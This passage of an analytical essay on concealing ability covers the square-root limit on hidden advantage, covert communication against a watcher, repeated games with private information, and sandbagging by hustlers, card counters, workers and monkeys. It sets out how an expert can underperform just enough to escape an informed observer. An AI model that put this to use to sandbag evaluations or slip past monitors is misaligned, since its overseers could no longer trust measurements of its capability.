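Krishnamurthy's 2025 monograph describes a more active observer, who chooses manoeuvres that reduce the chance of mistaking a radar that isn't maximising anything for one that is. But this observer still assumes that the radar's responses are genuine.

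## Hiding ability over many rounds

Someone hiding their ability gives up less in a single session by choosing the errors that hurt their results least. But a hustler who returns to the same poolroom every week gives the regulars more results to judge by each time, so an advantage too small to notice in one evening may be obvious after a year.

Suppose novices succeed at a task 70% of the time, while an expert at full effort succeeds 90% of the time. If the observer knows both figures, each result provides about 0.12 nats of evidence of expertise on average, and the likelihood ratio reaches 20 after about 26 tasks. If the expert deliberately succeeds only 75% of the time, and the observer knows that figure too, each result provides only 0.006 nats. Reaching the same ratio then takes about 490 tasks, 19 times as many, but the expert gives up three quarters of their advantage over novices.

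These figures are averages, and some experts will still look like novices after 26 tasks at full effort, when the evidence has a mean of 3 nats and a standard deviation of about 2. The mean grows in proportion to the number of tasks, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so an expert becomes less and less likely to look like a novice by chance.

More rounds help the observer detect a hidden expert only if the observer allows for concealment. An observer who expects every expert to show 90% accuracy will think any accuracy below about 81% looks more like a novice's, and further results will tend to strengthen that impression. The expert could therefore get 11 more successes than a novice in every 100 tasks indefinitely without being identified by this observer.

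### The square-root rule

An informed observer is much harder to fool for long. Let $q$ be the novices' accuracy and $d$ the expert's edge, meaning how far the accuracy they show exceeds $q$. When the edge is small, the expected evidence per task is approximately

$$\frac{d^2}{2q(1-q)}$$

If the total over $n$ tasks must stay below a limit $B$, the largest edge and the largest total gain are approximately

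$$d=\sqrt{\frac{2q(1-q)B}{n}},\qquad nd=\sqrt{2q(1-q)Bn}$$

The edge therefore has to shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the total gain grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. With four times as many tasks, the expert has to halve the edge and ends up with twice the gain. The table uses a limit of 3 nats.

| Tasks | Accuracy the expert can show | Extra successes | Extra successes at full effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81% | 11 | 20 |
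| 1,000 | 73.5% | 35 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 71.1% | 112 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 70.1% | 1,122 | 200,000 |

The rule allows the expert about as many extra successes as a lucky novice might get. A novice's number of successes has a standard deviation of 4.6 over 100 tasks and 46 over 10,000. With a limit of 3 nats, the expert can exceed the novices' average by about 2.4 standard deviations, however many tasks there are.

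That amount is already risky. An observer who drew a line halfway between the two averages would classify about 89% of experts and novices correctly. To reduce this to 59%, which is not much better than chance, the expert would have to accept a limit of 0.1 nats, which allows only 2 extra successes in 100 tasks, or 20 in 10,000.

The figures also depend on the expert spreading the edge evenly. An expert who made full effort on the first 26 tasks and then copied novices would use up the same 3 nats for only five extra successes. But to spread the edge evenly, the expert must know how many tasks there will be. If the edge instead shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$ on the $k$th task, the evidence grows slowly but eventually passes any limit.

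### Covert communication

Engineers know the same rule from secret radio transmissions. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) considers a sender, Alice, who wants to reach Bob over a noisy channel without a third person, Willie, noticing that she is transmitting. Willie can raise a false alarm when she is silent or miss her when she transmits. If he ignored his receiver and guessed, the probabilities of the two errors would add up to 1.

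Alice can keep the sum of Willie's false-alarm and missed-detection probabilities as close to 1 as she likes while sending on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ bits in $n$ uses of the channel, provided she knows a lower limit on the noise at Willie's receiver. If her message grows faster than $\sqrt{n}$, then over a long enough transmission either Willie detects her almost without error or Bob can't decode the message reliably. According to *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024), this square-root law also appears in steganography, which hides messages inside ordinary-looking material.

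The expert's problem is simpler in one respect, because a hustler needs only to win and has no message to deliver. Alice and Bob do have to communicate, and they share a secret key that Willie doesn't have.

Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, limit relative entropy (another name for the Kullback-Leibler divergence) and again find that the message can grow only as $\sqrt{n}$. Their result for channels with a finite set of signals requires that what Willie receives during silence does not look like a mixture of Alice's other signals. If it did, she could imitate silence exactly by sending those signals in the right proportions.

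A pool player may be able to do something similar. If the opponent remembers only how many games each of them won, the expert can win exactly as many games as a novice would, but choose to win the ones with the most money on them. The profit then grows in proportion to the number of games.

An expert can also beat the square-root rule if the observer is unsure how well novices perform. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) notes that Alice can keep sending at a constant rate if Willie is unsure how noisy his own receiver is. Similarly, if the observer knows only that novices succeed between 70% and 72% of the time, an expert can succeed 72% of the time indefinitely without being detected. After about 3,200 tasks, the expert has gained more than the square-root rule would allow. Many observers are probably this uncertain because real novices differ. Even someone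 who has measured the average novice precisely can't tell whether a stranger at 72% is an expert or a slightly better novice.

### When using knowledge gives it away

The limit of 3 nats was arbitrary. In a game, evidence harms the expert only if the opponent can act on it. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this problem in the 1960s. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) describes their set-up, in which chance picks one of several possible games and only player 1 learns which. The two players then play that game repeatedly, and whatever player 1 gains, player 2 loses.

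In the standard example, the game is equally likely to be $A$ or $B$:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In each round, player 1 chooses a row while player 2 chooses a column, and player 2 pays the number where the row and column meet. Both players see the moves, but player 2 doesn't find out what she has paid until the end.

Player 1 could use their knowledge at once by choosing the top row in game $A$ and the bottom row in game $B$. Player 2 has an even chance of choosing the wrong column in the first round, so player 1 earns 1/2 on average in that round. But player 2 can then infer the game from the row, so she chooses the column of zeros from the second round on, and player 1 earns nothing more.

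If player 1 ignores what they know and tosses a coin to choose the row, they earn an average of 1/4 per round, whatever player 2 does. By the third round, this has earned more than honest use of the knowledge ever will. In a game of known length, player 1 can do slightly better by tossing the coin until the last round and then using the knowledge. Over ten rounds, that earns 2.75 on average, compared with 2.5 for never using the knowledge and 0.5 for using it immediately. Cassas had a similar plan in the poolroom, where he saved his skill for the $20 games.

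### The concave envelope

Hiding everything isn't always best. Aumann and Maschler found a general answer, which starts with $u(p)$, the amount player 1 could earn per round without using what they know. Here $p$ is the probability that player 2 gives to game $A$. In the example, $u(p)=p(1-p)$, which is 1/4 when the two games are equally likely.

Their theorem concerns the average payoff per round when the game continues indefinitely. As *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) states it, the value of the game at the initial $p$ is the concavification (or concave envelope) of $u$, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $u$. Its graph is like a string stretched over the graph of $u$, following the peaks and running straight across the valleys.

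Player 1 reaches the straight parts by revealing some of what they know. They choose their first move at random, with different probabilities in the two games. After seeing it, player 2 raises or lowers her estimate of $p$, and from then on player 1 ignores what they know. Player 1 can choose any two values for her new estimate, as long as they average out to the original $p$. The payoff is then the average of $u$ at those two points, so it lies on the line between them.

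In the first example, the graph of $p(1-p)$ is a single hump without valleys, so the envelope is the same as $u$ and player 1 should reveal nothing. Aumann and Maschler's theory also covers games like this one, again with equal chances of $A$ and $B$:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\4&0&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&4&-2\\0&4&2\end{pmatrix}$$

If player 2 knows that the game is $A$, she chooses the middle column, and if she knows it is $B$, she chooses the left column. Player 1 gets 0 in both cases. If player 2 has no idea which game it is, she chooses the right column, where player 1 gets 0 on average by playing without using what they know. So player 1 averages 0 per round in the long run by revealing either everything or nothing.

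But suppose player 1 starts with the top row with probability 3/4 if the game is $A$ and 1/4 if it is $B$, then repeats the same row forever. After seeing the top row, player 2 thinks that the game is $A$ with probability 3/4. She would now lose an average of 3 per round by playing the left column and 1 by playing either of the others. She does no better after seeing the bottom row, so player 1 earns at least 1 per round. The graph of $u$ has peaks of height 1 at $p=1/4$ and $p=3/4$ with a valley between them, and the first move shifts player 2's belief from the valley to one of the peaks.

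Hiding an ability is worthwhile only if the other player could use that knowledge to their advantage. If we change each 1 in the first example to −1, player 1 should use their knowledge openly, because they can always choose the row of zeros and player 2 gains nothing by learning which game it is.

The theorem describes an endless game, in which one early win adds nothing to the average. In a game of $n$ rounds, the informed player can earn more than the envelope value, but Aumann and Maschler showed that the total excess grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$. The theorem also assumes that only one player has something to hide. If both do, as when two hustlers play each other, the endless game may have no value, meaning that the most one player can guarantee is less than the lowest payoff the other can hold them to.

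*Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) covers opponents who receive only a signal about each move. The theorem still holds, but $u$ has to include every way of playing that leaves those signals uninformative. Someone whose opponent sees less can therefore use more of what they know, as the pool player can when the opponent only counts the games.

### Whether the opponent tries harder or gives up

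In most contests, people also choose how much effort to make. An opponent who learns that she faces a strong player may try harder, in which case the strong player would benefit from looking weak. Or she may decide she has little chance and save her energy, in which case the strong player would benefit from her knowing.

Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, includes a simple model of such a contest. Two players compete for a prize worth 1. Player $i$ makes an effort $m_i$, which costs $m_i/c_i$, and wins with probability $m_i/(m_1+m_2)$. A higher $c_i$ makes effort cheaper, so we can treat it as ability. If player 2 is sure of player 1's ability, she makes the effort

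$$m_2=c_1\left(\frac{c_2}{c_1+c_2}\right)^2$$

Suppose player 1 has an ability of 4, but player 2 might think it is 1. The table shows how much this mistake is worth against three opponents.

| Opponent's ability | Her effort if she expects a strong player | Her effort if she expects a weak player | Strong player's payoff if recognised | Strong player's payoff if taken for weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
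| 1 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Looking weak helps a strong player against an equally strong opponent but hurts them against a weak one. The effect reverses when the opponent's ability equals the square root of the product of player 1's two possible abilities, here $\sqrt{1\times4}=2$. Slantchev assumes that the opponent's ability is above this threshold and proves that a strong player's payoff then falls as the opponent becomes more convinced that the player is strong. He names the result after Sun Tzu, who advised generals to pretend to be weak.

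Denter, Morgan and Sisak (2022), in *Showing Off or Laying Low*, study a newcomer who can spend resources to demonstrate their talent before competing with an incumbent whose talent everyone knows. In their 2018 working paper, Denter and colleagues found that talented newcomers may want to look ordinary, or ordinary ones may want to look talented, depending on how talented newcomers tend to be compared with the incumbent. In equilibrium, meaning when neither side could gain by changing only its own behaviour, only exceptionally talented newcomers show off.

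Showing off then helps both sides, because the incumbent doesn't waste effort on a contest she will probably lose. Both sides also gain in the first row of the table, where an opponent with an ability of 1 earns 0.04 if she recognises the strong player and nothing if she takes them for weak. Denter and colleagues suggest that this is why norms against showing off arise where total effort matters. Such norms do harm if the aim is to select the better contestant.

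### Holding back in the first round

The table treats the opponent's belief as fixed, but in a repeated contest she forms it from the first round, knowing that a strong player may have held back. Even so, *Repeated Contests with Asymmetric Information* (Münster, 2009) shows that if contestants can observe each other's effort, a high-ability contestant sometimes makes little effort in an early round to appear to have little ability. Economists call this a ratchet effect and have looked for it in experiments on workers who hide how productive they are.

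The contestants make less effort in total than they would in two unrelated contests, and they are better off. The organiser is worse off, whether the aim is to get the most effort or to have the best contestant win. Münster points out in a working paper that someone who values winning less sometimes wins because a stronger rival held back.

In other models too, strong players hide their ability only some of the time or only in part. In Kubitz's *Two-Stage Contests with Private Information* (2023), the only symmetric equilibrium has partial pooling in the first stage, so some contestants of different abilities produce the same output. Catepillán, Figueroa and Lemus (2026) find that a strong challenger gains by appearing weak when the opponent is strong. In their model, players see only who won the first contest, and because the players randomise, that result never fully reveals the challenger's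 ability.

A strong player may also hold back to get an easier opponent. *Sandbagging* (Kräkel, 2011) analyses a two-period contest in which strong players withhold effort in the first period to avoid meeting each other in the second. If ability affects the first result more than effort does, all the strong players may hold back together. Under other conditions they face a coordination problem, because they prefer different arrangements.

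The incentive to hide strength reverses if some contestants always fight as hard as they can. In *Repeated Contests with Commitment*, contestants don't know which rivals will do this. Calculating players therefore also fight as hard as they can in the early contests, because looking like an unconditional fighter intimidates later rivals. So whether an expert should hide their strength depends on whether the opponent would respond to strength by preparing or by retreating.

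### Feints in a crisis

A country in a dispute wants to look strong during negotiations to get better terms, but if war breaks out, it would rather have looked weak. Slantchev's main model is about this dilemma, and his example is China's entry into the Korean War.

In late November 1950, the US Far East Command estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in North Korea. China had secretly moved more than 300,000 troops there. Soldiers who had to march by day had orders to stand still if an aircraft appeared. General MacArthur began an offensive on 24 November, and a Chinese counterattack defeated it. The economist Thomas Schelling found the secrecy hard to explain, because an open show of force might have deterred the offensive.

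In the model, a challenger demands a share of something valuable. The opponent can accept or refuse, and refusing leads to war. Before fighting, she can pay to arm herself, but this is worthwhile only against a strong challenger.

Suppose a weak challenger wins 20% of wars against an unprepared opponent and 15% against an armed one, while a strong challenger wins 90% and 60%. War costs each side 5% of the prize, and arming costs the opponent another 10%. The opponent should arm if she thinks the challenger has more than a 20% chance of being strong. If she starts at 50%, the model has the equilibrium shown in the table, where she refuses the low demand 40% of the time. Any refusal rate from about 35% to 47% would also work, but above 47%, weak challengers would do better by making the high demand.

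| | Low demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the prize demanded | 39% | 75% |
| Weak challengers who make it | All | None |
| Strong challengers who make it | 25% | 75% |
| Chance that the opponent refuses | 40% | 88% |
| Opponent arms before fighting | No | Yes |
| Strong challenger's average payoff, as a share of the prize | 57% | 57% |

A strong challenger does equally well with a high or a low demand. The high demand brings better terms but a much greater risk of war against an armed opponent. With the low demand, the challenger gives up some of the prize in negotiation but has a good chance of fighting an unprepared opponent.

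The opponent fully expects these feints. After a low demand, she correctly gives the challenger a 20% chance of being strong, but at that level arming isn't worth the price. If more strong challengers made the low demand, she would start to arm against it, and the feint would lose its purpose. With $p$ as the probability of strength she starts with and $q_a$ as the level at which she arms, the share of strong challengers who feign weakness is

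$$\phi=\frac{(1-p)\,q_a}{p\,(1-q_a)}$$

Suspicion therefore makes feints rarer without eliminating them. If the opponent starts at 25% instead of 50%, three strong challengers in four feign weakness. If she starts at 80%, only about one in 16 does. (One sentence in Slantchev's paper gives the opposite direction, but his formula and its derivative both give this one.)

A bigger reward for deception also makes it rarer. If a strong challenger's chance of beating an unprepared opponent rises from 90% to 95%, the share of strong challengers who feign weakness falls from 25% to 20%. The opponent has more to lose by being unprepared, so she now arms once she thinks there is a 17% chance that the challenger is strong. Raising her cost of arming from 10% to 15% of the prize instead increases the share who feign weakness to two thirds.

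The model doesn't prove that countries behave this way. It has other equilibria, including one in which the demand always reveals the challenger's strength, and Slantchev prefers the one with feints partly because it leaves the challenger better off. His account of Korea also assumes that China would rather have stopped the advance without fighting. Some historians have argued that China wanted the war, in which case its secrecy needs no special explanation. Slantchev rejects that view, but one disputed case is weak evidence for a general pattern.

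Slantchev's model suggests that open debate can hurt democratic leaders by revealing their resolve, although other researchers have argued that it helps them by making their threats credible. In the model, a strong leader who can't hide their resolve has to run a greater risk of war to get the same terms, and a weak one has to accept less. In his example, a weak challenger can demand 39% of the prize when some strong challengers are pretending to be weak, but an opponent who is certain that the challenger is weak concedes only 25% without a fight.

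## What people and animals give up by hiding ability

Slantchev's strong challengers pay for looking weak by asking for a smaller share of the prize. A pool hustler pays in lost games, and a factory worker who wants to keep an easy target pays in wages. Hiding an ability is worthwhile if

$$L<pG$$

Here $L$ is what the expert loses by performing badly, $G$ is how much more they will earn later if it works, and $p$ is the chance that it does.

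### Pool and blackjack

Suppose a hustler deliberately loses three $1 games to tempt the opponent into playing two games at $20. If the hustler wins 90% of games at full effort, the two $20 games earn $32 on average, so the plan pays if the opponent accepts more than about 9% of the time. A hustler who wins only 60% of games earns $8 on average from the same two games, and needs the opponent to accept more than about 38% of the time.

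The cost may be more than $3. If the opponent would have kept playing for $1 against a visibly better player, each thrown game also costs the 80 cents that the 90% player would have won on average. The total is then $5.40, and the opponent has to accept 17% of the time.

Thanks to his handicap, Cassas had recovered his early losses and was up by between $7.50 and $20 when he raised the stakes by offering $20 games.

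The hustlers whom Ned Polsky studied tried never to show their real ability, even while winning. They kept their wins narrow and passed up difficult shots that would have given them away. This did them little harm in any one game, but it meant they couldn't become known for their best play. A tournament winner gets prize money, but future opponents learn how good the winner is. According to WBUR's *Hustler Days* (2004), a review of a book by R. A. Dyer, Wimpy Lassiter sometimes lived on tournament money and sometimes earned much more from people who took him for a fat, loud drunk. If they judged him by his manner, he may not have had to miss many shots on purpose.

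Casinos may stop card counters from playing blackjack. A counter keeps track of the cards already dealt and bets more when the remaining ones favour the player. To look like an ordinary gambler, the counter can deliberately make some wrong bets or plays.

Insurance is a good example because its cost is easy to calculate. When the dealer's visible card is an ace, players can make a side bet of up to half their original bet that the hidden card is worth ten. The side bet pays two to one, so if a share $t$ of the unseen cards are worth ten, each dollar bet earns an average of $3t-1$ dollars, which is positive only if $t$ is above one third.

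Casual blackjack players often insure a strong hand, such as two tens, even though holding those tens makes it less likely that the dealer's hidden card is a ten. At the start of a six-deck game, 94 of the other 309 cards are worth ten, so insuring two tens loses 8.7% of the side bet on average, or 44 cents if the original bet is $10. The situation comes up about 0.7 times in 100 hands, so a card counter could copy this habit for roughly 30 cents per 100 hands.

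Disguising the size of the bets costs much more. Suppose a counter bets $10 on 90 hands with a disadvantage of 0.5%, and $100 on ten hands with an advantage of 2%. The expected profit is $15.50. An observer who also counts cards will notice that the large bets always come when the counter has the advantage. To weaken that pattern, the counter could also bet $100 on ten of the unfavourable hands, which would reduce the expected profit by $4.50, to $11.

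The card counter gains more time at the table. To earn the same total, a player who gives up $4.50 of every $15.50 has to last 41% longer before the casino intervenes. The insurance bets pay for themselves if they let the counter play 2% longer.

### Golf handicaps and chess ratings

Cassas had to negotiate his handicap with each victim. Golfers and chess players get theirs from a formula, so those who want an easier contest have to worsen their results for long enough to change their handicap.

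Under the World Handicap System, introduced in 2020, a golfer's handicap index is the average of the best eight of their last 20 scores, adjusted for course difficulty. Playing one bad round on purpose therefore barely raises the index. If a golfer's scores have a standard deviation of three strokes, replacing one random round with a terrible one raises it by about a tenth of a stroke. Ruining 12 of the 20 rounds raises it by about 2.8 strokes, because the index then averages all eight remaining honest rounds instead of the best eight of 20.

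Ruining more rounds would raise the index faster, but the system also limits how far it can rise above the golfer's lowest index of the past year. It halves the part of any rise beyond three strokes and caps the total rise at five, so a golfer whose scores imply a rise of seven strokes gets five. Winning by too much can also undo some of the rise, because a score at least seven strokes better than the index lowers the index by an extra stroke, and a score at least ten strokes better lowers it by two.

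The limit on handicap increases applies only once a golfer has 20 scores on record, so it doesn't constrain someone who plays badly from the start. A dishonest golfer can also keep a high handicap without playing worse, by not reporting good rounds. The formula can't detect a missing score, so clubs depend on other players to notice.

The US Chess Federation sets a floor below which a player's rating can't fall. The floor is the player's highest established rating minus 200 points, rounded down to the nearest hundred, so someone whose highest established rating is 1850 has a floor of 1600. If they are still as strong as they were at 1850, they can expect to score about 81% against opponents rated 1600, so the floor limits their advantage but still leaves it large. The federation can also set a higher floor for someone who wins a large prize in a section for weaker players.

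A rating floor, which stops a player's rating from falling below a set level, can hurt honest players. Someone whose play has declined with age may keep a rating above their current strength and lose most of their games.

An experienced player can avoid a rating floor by opening a new anonymous account on a website, which gamers call smurfing. Wins soon raise the new account's rating, so a player who wants to keep facing weaker opponents has to keep losing. A player with a true strength of 1850 and a rating of 1600 must lose about 38% of their games on purpose to hold their score at 50%. If the gap is 400 points instead of 250, the share rises to 45%, and it never goes above half, however strong the player is.

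The rating formula usually counts a loss the same whether or not money was at stake. A player can therefore lose free games on purpose and try hard in games with prizes, just as the expert made all their errors on the $1 decisions.

### Holding back at work

Piece-rate pay gives workers a fixed sum for each item they finish. A worker who speeds up earns more at first, but the employer may then cut the rate or raise the target. Workers who anticipate this produce less than they could, which is known as the ratchet effect.

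*Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) collects accounts from American industry of why workers limit their output. In one, a man fitting brass plates in a woodworking plant found he could easily exceed the usual number. His colleagues warned him that if the boss noticed, everyone would have to match it and the rates would fall. In another, workers learned from experience how far their earnings could rise above a normal day's wage before the employer cut the rate.

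An employer could promise not to cut the rate, but workers might have little reason to believe it. The employer could reclassify the job, or give it to new workers at a lower rate, without formally breaking the promise.

Accounts like these don't establish how much the workers could have produced. To measure that, Cardella and Depew paid students to fill and seal envelopes in two ten-minute periods. Each envelope held a return envelope and a fundraising letter that the university's alumni association actually sent. Everyone earned 20 cents per envelope in the first period, and 42 people earned the same rate in the second regardless of their output. Because these 42 had no reason to hold back, their results showed how much people could produce.

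Another 45 people knew that if they finished more than 29 envelopes in the first period, their rate would fall to 10 cents in the second. In the other two conditions, the students worked in groups of seven, and everyone's rate fell if at least four members finished more than 29. Some of these groups had three minutes to talk in private before starting.

| First period | People | Average output | Finished 29 or fewer | Finished 28 or 29 |
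|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate fixed | 42 | 34.6 | 24% | 2% |
| Rate depends on own output | 45 | 29.4 | 71% | 36% |
| Rate depends on group | 42 | 33.5 | 29% | 10% |
| Rate depends on group, members talk first | 49 | 31.7 | 53% | 37% |

People whose own output determined the rate finished 15% fewer envelopes on average than people on a fixed rate. If both groups were equally capable, about 34 of the 45 people in the first group could have exceeded the limit of 29 envelopes. Only 13 did, so about 21 of the 34, or three in five, held back.

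The workers who held back also left evidence of it. Of the 42 people on a fixed rate, one finished 28 or 29 envelopes, so an employer would expect about one in a group of 45. Instead there were 16, and probably about 15 of them were holding back. Someone who stopped at 24 would have been much harder to tell from a slow worker, but would have lost another 20 cents for each additional envelope left unfinished.

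#### What the workers gained and lost

The reward for holding back was fixed in advance in the experiment, so we can calculate whether workers earned more by doing it. The table shows a typical worker's earnings, based on the experiment's averages. To separate the effects of lower pay and holding back, Cardella and Depew later ran another condition in which 51 people knew that their rate would fall to 10 cents whatever they did. These people averaged 43.6 envelopes in the second period, and the table uses that figure for someone who works at full speed and accepts the cut.

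| | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, rate falls | 34.6 envelopes, $6.92 | 43.6 envelopes, $4.36 | $11.28 |
| Holds back, second-period output unaffected | 29 envelopes, $5.80 | 44.6 envelopes, $8.92 | $14.72 |
| Holds back, second-period output as observed | 29 envelopes, $5.80 | 39.8 envelopes, $7.96 | $13.76 |

Holding back costs $1.12 in the first period and brings in several dollars more in the second. But although most people who faced the limit had kept the higher pay rate, the group averaged only 39.8 envelopes in the second period, 9% fewer than the people whose rate had certainly fallen.

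Cardella and Depew attribute the difference to lost practice. People on a fixed rate finished 29% more envelopes in the second period than in the first, and many had found faster methods, such as filling a whole stack before sealing any. People who held back got less practice and had less reason to look for a better method. They may also have got used to a slower pace, and the experiment can't distinguish this from a failure to learn.

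The average of 39.8 includes people who didn't hold back. If the whole 9% loss fell on the 21 or so who did, each finished about eight fewer envelopes in the second period and lost $1.60. A typical worker would still come out ahead, but the fastest might not. Cardella and Depew calculate that someone who could finish 54 envelopes and then 63 would earn $18.40 by holding back and $17.10 by working at full speed. Losing $1.60 would more than cancel that $1.30 gain.

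So hiding an ability for long enough can reduce it. The envelope task lasted 20 minutes, and the effect may be larger or smaller for a skill that takes years to learn. But a worker who always stays below the limit has no chance to become as good as they could have been.

#### When the whole group decides

The groups of seven who couldn't talk worked at nearly full speed, though each member would have liked the others to hold back. One person's restraint preserves the higher rate only if exactly three of the other six exceed the limit. If the others all work at full speed, the chance of that is about 12%. The higher rate is worth about $4.56 to a typical worker, so the expected gain from holding back is 54 cents. That is about half of the $1.12 it costs to hold back, even ignoring any lost practice.

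Talking didn't change this calculation, and partitions between the desks kept anyone from seeing who broke an agreement, but more people still held back. A promise to the group may have been enough, or talking may have persuaded people that their own restraint would make a difference. The effect on average output is less certain than the effect on the number who stopped at 28 or 29. When Cardella and Depew compared the averages of whole sessions, the difference from the fixed rate fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This comparison is the safer one because people in a group had influenced each other.

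An employer who wants to discourage hiding could therefore judge workers as a group and keep them apart. But a group can coordinate fairly easily when a limit is based on how many people exceed it. A limit on total output might be harder to agree on.

#### Competition between employers and between workers

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, studied the same incentive with a simpler task. Each worker had high or low ability and chose high or low output in each of two periods. After seeing the first output, the firm in effect decided how much to charge the worker for the right to work. Many high-ability workers chose low output to avoid the higher charge they could expect if they revealed their ability.

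The ratchet effect almost disappeared when Charness and colleagues introduced competition among firms or among workers. A firm that charges a good worker too much can lose them to a rival, so a good worker has less to fear from being recognised. If workers compete for places, someone who looks unproductive may not get a second period. In the condition above, competition among firms reduces $G$ and competition among workers raises $L$.

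In an earlier experiment by Chaudhuri, most able participants revealed their ability in the first period. Cardella and Depew point out that participants playing the employer seldom raised their demands afterwards, so able participants would have gained very little by hiding their ability.

There is some evidence from outside the laboratory. In Bellemare and Shearer's experiment at a tree-planting firm, low output in a trial period could earn workers a higher rate per tree, and they planted less than in a comparison period. Macartney found falls in students' results consistent with teachers avoiding higher targets, but the results may have fallen for other reasons. Allen and Lueck found little sign of the effect in farming contracts. The envelope experiment was so informative because it measured what people could do at full speed, which most workplaces have no measurement of.

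### Pretending to know less

A worker who deliberately slows down loses pay, and a hustler who misses on purpose loses the game. Someone who only claims to be bad at a game gives up nothing in the game itself. The psychologists Bryan Gibson and Daniel Sachau count both kinds of behaviour as sandbagging, which they define as falsely claiming inability, or faking a demonstration of it, to lower other people's expectations.

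Good and bad players can both easily say that they haven't practised for months, so the claim is weak evidence of poor ability. A missed shot is better evidence because a strong player who misses on purpose risks losing money, although the opponent may not realise how little is at risk in a $1 game.

James Shepperd and Robert Socherman reported in 1997 that the people who feigned incompetence before a contest scored low on Machiavellianism, a measure of how willing someone is to manipulate others. This is surprising for a manipulative tactic, but perhaps people who doubt that they can win openly are more attracted to one that might make the opponent relax.

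At work, people also play dumb to avoid sharing what they know. Catherine Connelly and colleagues distinguish this from giving an incomplete or misleading answer, and from openly refusing with a reason. Someone who claims not to know how the accounting software works saves the time of explaining it and may keep an advantage over a colleague, but they give up the credit for knowing it. If their manager needs an expert next month, they may be passed over for a job they wanted.

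The employees in Becker and Martin's reports who performed badly to avoid a transfer faced the same difficulty. A bad impression affects more than the decision it was meant to influence. Unlike the hustler, who can leave town, an employee has to keep working with people who now think less of them, or explain a sudden improvement.

### Monkeys that perform badly beside their superiors

Subordinate animals sometimes perform worse when dominant ones are present. Drea and Wallen (1999), in *Low-status monkeys “play dumb” when learning in mixed social groups*, tested whether such animals know less or just don't show what they know. They trained a colony of 55 rhesus monkeys to separate on command into two groups, one of high-ranking families and one of low-ranking families.

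The monkeys had to learn which of two colours led to food. They worked on one colour problem with the whole colony present and another with the dominant and subordinate monkeys separated. Drea and Wallen then swapped the settings and gave the monkeys both problems again. The dominant monkeys did well throughout, but the subordinates did well only when the dominant monkeys were absent, regardless of the setting they had learned in.

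The reversal matters because a subordinate that failed in the full colony might not have learned the colours there. The subordinates had already solved one problem apart from the dominant monkeys, yet they did badly on it once the dominant monkeys joined them. They hadn't forgotten the answer, because they did well whenever they were apart. On the other problem, which they first met in the full colony, they did well as soon as they were separated. This suggests that they had learned the colours while performing badly, although some could have learned them quickly after the separation.

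Aggression was rare during the tests, and Drea and Wallen conclude that the subordinates probably held back voluntarily. The phrase "play dumb" in the paper's title is a stronger claim, because it suggests the monkeys wanted others to think they were ignorant.

#### What a subordinate gains

A low-ranking monkey that stays away from the food loses a meal but avoids a possible fight. If a fight would harm it as much as missing 50 pieces of food, it should hold back whenever taking a piece carries more than a 2% risk of a fight. It may lose even less by holding back if the dominant monkey would have taken the food anyway.

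This weakens the argument based on the lack of aggression. There may have been so few fights because the subordinates held back. A monkey that has learned to keep away from its superiors will rarely be attacked, but it may still be afraid.

*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment to deny conspecifics access* describes the same trade-off. Dominant animals have more ways to secure food in a conflict, while avoiding conflict is particularly important for subordinates. But an animal that avoids the food altogether gets nothing, so it does better if it can come back later.

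Many primates can adjust their behaviour around food when a dominant animal is present. In a typical experiment, a subordinate learns how to reach food and then gets the chance to take it, either while a dominant animal can steal it or after that animal has left. *Social inhibition and behavioural flexibility when the context changes* (Amici, Call and colleagues, 2018) reports that chimpanzees, mangabeys, Tonkean macaques and brown capuchins have all made this adjustment in such tests, and lemurs have to some degree. In an earlier comparison of spider monkeys, long-tailed macaques and capuchins, all three species held back near a dominant animal, but spider monkeys were the best at going for the food once the dominant animal had left.

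Hiding then only delays the subordinate in getting the food. Going straight to it would have shown the dominant animal where it was. This is closer to real concealment than the rhesus monkeys' behaviour, because the subordinate benefits from the other animal's ignorance. But the subordinate doesn't need to think about what the other animal knows, since it could just have learned that food tends to disappear when a superior is nearby.

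#### Holding back as a skill

Amici and colleagues tested how well six species could resist reaching for something they wanted. An animal pulled one of two platforms to choose between a large grape and one about half its diameter. The chosen grape rolled into a bowl, and the other disappeared. In the main condition, another animal sat in the next room and could reach one of the bowls. When the large grape was on that side, the first animal was better off choosing the small one.

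Orangutans and chimpanzees were the best at holding back, and gorillas and capuchins were the worst. All the species improved with experience. But an animal that learns to choose the small grape may keep choosing it even when nobody else can reach the large one. Orangutans and spider monkeys were the best at switching back to the large grape, and bonobos and capuchins were the worst.

An animal that makes this mistake loses most of the available food. In a session of 12 trials, the large grape was within the animal's own reach in six. An animal that always pulled for the large grape got six large grapes. One that switched correctly also got six small grapes, which together contained less food than one large grape. An animal that always chose the small grape got only the six small ones. Because switching added so little food and choosing the small grape too often could lose so much, an animal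 that kept pulling for the large grape may still have been capable of switching.

The subordinate rhesus monkeys performed badly in the full colony but well in their own group, so they were not just failing out of habit. This difference also counts against a general loss of motivation, but concealment and fear could explain it equally well.

#### Concealment, fear and distraction

*The relationship between social rank and spatial learning in pheasants, Phasianus colchicus* lists other ways rank can affect performance. Low-ranking animals may be more stressed, get less food, or have fewer chances to try the task. In one study of apes, subordinates were unlikely to approach a task while the dominant animal was present.

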